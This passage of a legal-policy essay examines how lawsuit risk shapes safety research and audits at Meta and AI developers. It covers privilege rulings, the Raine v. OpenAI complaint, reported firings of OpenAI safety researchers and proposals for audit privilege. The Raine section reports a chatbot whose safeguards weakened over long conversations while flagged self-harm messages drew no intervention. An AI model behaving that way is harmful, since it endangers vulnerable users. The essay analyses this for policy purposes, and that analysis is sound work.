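Lawsuits against Meta have given courts a rare look at lawyers' advice to safety researchers. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta produced four documents in discovery, then reclaimed them as privileged. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand them over.

The four documents described in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related suits in federal court. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to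 block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about researchers' planned presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

The judge assumed that the documents were privileged but applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta told Bloomberg its discussions with lawyers were routine and appropriate, and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

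Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn the order, and the court refused on 16 July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Meta had to show a "clear and indisputable" right to relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. Because this test is demanding, the refusal does not mean that the appeal judges would have made the same order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* supported Meta, arguing that the exception now threatened to cover routine legal advice. Companies that want to obey unclear laws do need candid advice, including advice on how to describe research accurately. But the argument is much weaker for advice to remove a finding because an investigator might read it.

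Federal judges in California have been more protective of Meta's privilege claims. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports a January ruling that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about the company's research on young users. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ruled that an employee's messages with in-house lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck were privileged. But he ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The states might learn what changed by comparing the versions, even if they never see the lawyers' advice.

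A federal judge ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims over 300 documents after plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". They pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

Privilege disputes concern research that someone at least proposed in writing. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes newly public documents indicating that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research, because an earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). That concern involves both publicity and lawsuits, which are hard to separate.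 These cases show that legal risk influenced research at one company, but not how many studies it prevented.

### Lawsuits that use AI developers' own tests

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* relies heavily on the company's safety work. It alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned testing of GPT-4o to about a week. It contrasts the model's perfect score on single-prompt tests of requests for self-harm instructions with its score of about 73% in later tests with longer conversations. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

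The count of 377 messages exists only because OpenAI had built a system to look for them, and the lower score came from a more realistic test that the company adopted later. A cautious lawyer might conclude that better measurement produces evidence that hurts the developer, but testing less would not prevent this kind of suit, because the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for testing too little. A developer that tested less would face that allegation instead, which is somewhat harder to prove.

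### The dismissals at OpenAI

An audit also depends on whether employees feel free to tell the auditor what they know. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the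 firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts do not settle who is right, and neither connects the firings to lawsuit risk. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, even with evaluators it has invited in. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less, whatever the reason for the firings.

The law gives limited protection to developers' employees who speak with outside evaluators. The retaliation ban in California's AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees but not the developer's. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to officials or to managers with authority over the problem, but it does not expressly protect conversations with outside evaluators. A clear written agreement on what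 staff may discuss would help both sides, and a court could later check whether the developer had followed it.

### Protecting audits from plaintiffs

If legal risk discourages testing, legislators could make audits privileged. In the example of the medical fault, a privilege would stop plaintiffs from using the test record and cut the developer's cost of testing and repairing from $1.1 million to $0.9 million. This would lead to more testing only if plaintiffs could prove, in 45% to 55% of cases, that a developer that hadn't tested should have known of the fault.

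The same privilege would make some developers less likely to fix what they found. Suppose the developer has discovered the fault, and plaintiffs who cannot see the record have only a 15% chance of proving negligence. Ignoring the fault would cost it an expected $1.5 million, less than the $2 million repair. If plaintiffs could use the record and had a 90% chance of winning, ignoring the fault would cost an expected $9 million. A privilege helps most when a developer wants to fix its faults and fears only that its records will be used against it, but a legislator cannot easily tell such developers from the others.

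American states have tried protecting environmental audits from use as evidence. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993, and more than twenty states followed with privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. The privilege typically kept a company's voluntary audit out of evidence unless the company had failed to promptly correct the violations it found or had used the privilege to hide fraud. Prosecutors and environmental groups objected that neighbours would lose access to information about pollution that affected them.

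The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed privilege and offered lower penalties instead. Under a policy adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the entire punitive part of the penalty. A company that finds the violation by chance but meets the other conditions can get a 75% reduction. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm. The agency can still collect what the company saved by breaking the law, so a company does not profit from delaying compliance.

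The EPA's policy differs from a privilege mainly because it rewards a company for revealing a violation rather than for keeping it secret. The policy does not protect the company from private lawsuits, but the agency at least learns about the problem.

Research offers little evidence that privilege encourages auditing. A 1998 survey of manufacturing plants by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that state privilege and immunity laws had increased auditing. Such surveys can miss small effects, and many large companies already audited themselves.

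Reductions in punishment seem to have more effect on disclosure, particularly where inspectors are active. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they received immunity for what they reported. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and that companies with poor records were less likely to. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found no evidence that auditing improved long-run compliance among Michigan manufacturers.

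These results suggest that forgiveness works best alongside a real chance of getting caught. For AI, that chance comes largely from lawsuits, since no American agency inspects AI assistants as the EPA inspects factories. An audit privilege is meant to encourage developers to look for problems, but it would weaken the main external pressure on them.

Medicine has a more careful version of the privilege. Since 2005, federal law has let hospitals report errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which analyse reports from many hospitals and advise them on prevention. The reports and analysis are privileged, with narrow exceptions, but the patient's medical record is not, so an injured patient can still find out what drug she received and sue over it.

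In a 2019 report, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. About 80% of those hospitals said its feedback had helped to prevent future events, though this figure reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than a measured fall in injuries. Older evidence on protecting doctors who review each other's work is less encouraging. *State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow, 1999) found no sign that stronger state protections led hospitals to discipline more doctors.

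Hospitals and patients have also disputed in court what the 2005 law covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not protect reports that state law already required a hospital to keep. Otherwise a hospital could have made mandatory records secret by sending them to a safety organisation.

An equivalent rule for AI could protect what employees say in a review of a near miss and what the reviewers recommend. Conversation logs, test questions, scores and the dates on which managers learned of a fault would remain open to discovery, as medical records do. The woman with the haemorrhage could still prove the 2% error rate and the postponed fix. Engineers would have less reason to fear that a blunt comment in a meeting would be used in court. Developers could also share information about faults through an intermediary, which matters because several companies' models may make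 the same mistake.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for data breaches. They would protect the investigation whether or not a lawyer took part, but require the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. They also want to limit the use of later security improvements as evidence. Most courts already exclude repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, although they may still admit the tests that led to the repair. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection doesn't create "a liability gap". Avoiding that gap is essential, and a safe harbour can protect a researcher who finds a fault without also protecting a developer that ignores it.

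### When silence looks bad

If a developer hides its audit or never commissions one, jurors may suspect that it feared what the audit would show. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how this kind of suspicion can lead people to disclose information.

Suppose every developer has an honest audit score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and jurors know that every developer has one. If jurors assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 will reveal its score. The developers still silent then average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs too. This continues until silence is as damaging as the worst score.

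The argument fails if jurors do not know whether a score exists. If only half of developers have been audited, those with scores below about 41 can stay silent and pass for unaudited developers. The cutoff falls to about 24 if nine in ten have been audited. A rule that makes hidden audits easier to detect therefore makes hiding them less useful.

But forcing developers to disclose voluntary audits can discourage them from commissioning any. In the half-audited example, jurors give a silent developer a score of 41, while a developer that commissions an audit and may hide a bad result can expect an average of about 59. If the law made developers publish every result, jurors would infer from silence only that a developer had no audit, and would give it 50. An audit would also produce 50 on average, so nobody would pay for one. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure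 of Product Risks*, found a similar trade-off. Compulsory disclosure reveals more of what firms know, but it gives them less reason to investigate risks because they can't withhold bad news.

Registering every audit before it begins would help to stop auditor shopping, but if audits are voluntary, a developer that expects a poor result may choose not to have one. Discovery also discourages audits, though to a lesser degree, because it exposes the result only if someone sues.

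In California, jurors may distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence, and may consider whether the party deliberately suppressed evidence. But they may not draw any inference from a party's use of a privilege. A privilege for AI audits would therefore let a developer withhold a terrible audit and would also remove the pressure to disclose it, because jurors could not hold the refusal against the developer.

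Companies that expect a lawsuit have a duty to preserve evidence but generally no duty to create it, so not commissioning an audit is different from suppressing one. To fault a developer for not having an audit, a plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonable developer would have commissioned one, much as a reasonable tug owner would have bought a radio. That argument is weak while few developers have their medical answers audited, but it will become stronger if audits become common and affordable.

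### The objection that voluntary audits become compulsory

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued in a letter to McNerney on 25 August 2026 that telling courts to consider an audit could create "substantial practical pressure for companies to obtain audits defensively", although SB 813 describes audits as voluntary. It asked legislators to state that the absence of an audit, a decision not to hire an IVO, or a failure to follow an identified standard could not by itself establish negligence, fault or liability.

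The enacted law, which GovBuddy reproduces, grants only part of this request, by providing that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. The litigation clause covers only an audit that "has been performed", so it neither makes a missing audit relevant nor stops a plaintiff from mentioning one. A judge would have to decide whether the omission tends to prove carelessness in that case.

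The Alliance is right that the clause creates some pressure. If jurors hear that a competitor had its assistant audited, they will probably ask why the defendant did not. But the pressure is fairly small because the clause gives an audit so little weight, and a developer can answer that no suitable standard existed or that its own tests were better. The request was also modest, because it would still have let plaintiffs use a missing audit alongside other evidence.

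Some of this pressure is useful. In the weak-liability example, treating a missing audit as a failed one did far more to encourage care than rewarding a pass. But small firms might buy cheap audits just to have something to show a jury, which would favour the superficial work and lenient auditors that the law should discourage. A judge could reduce this danger by letting jurors consider a missing audit only if a competent audit covering the risk that caused the injury was available at reasonable cost.

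The Alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. These may be better suited to many ordinary business uses of AI, but companies may still fear creating evidence, because a plaintiff can normally use a company's own assessment against it more easily than an outside auditor's report. The cybersecurity safe harbours, by contrast, give businesses a reason to put things in writing, since they need a written programme to use the defence. Developers will write more candidly if a written record can help them as well as hurt them.

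### What changes when audits are mandatory

A compulsory audit, like the annual one in Illinois's SB 315, means developers can't choose not to look for problems, at least among the risks that the auditor must examine. It also makes a developer's silence about the findings easier to interpret, because jurors and lawyers know that a report exists. The developer can't withhold the report just by calling it legal advice. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that technical work does not become privileged merely because a law requires it or a lawyer coordinates it.

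Developers would still have reasons to keep damaging findings out of the audit report. They could press for a narrow scope, send their most cautious employees to interviews, or argue over the report's wording, as the lawyers for breached companies did. They could also do less voluntary testing on subjects that audits don't have to cover. For example, an Illinois audit of plans to prevent catastrophes would give a developer no reason to run the drug test that helped the woman with the haemorrhage.

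Rules about what an audit report must contain can limit some of this avoidance. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to report anything they could not assess. If a developer blocked access to its medical test results, the auditors might state in writing that they could not examine the results, and a plaintiff's lawyer could show that statement to the jury.
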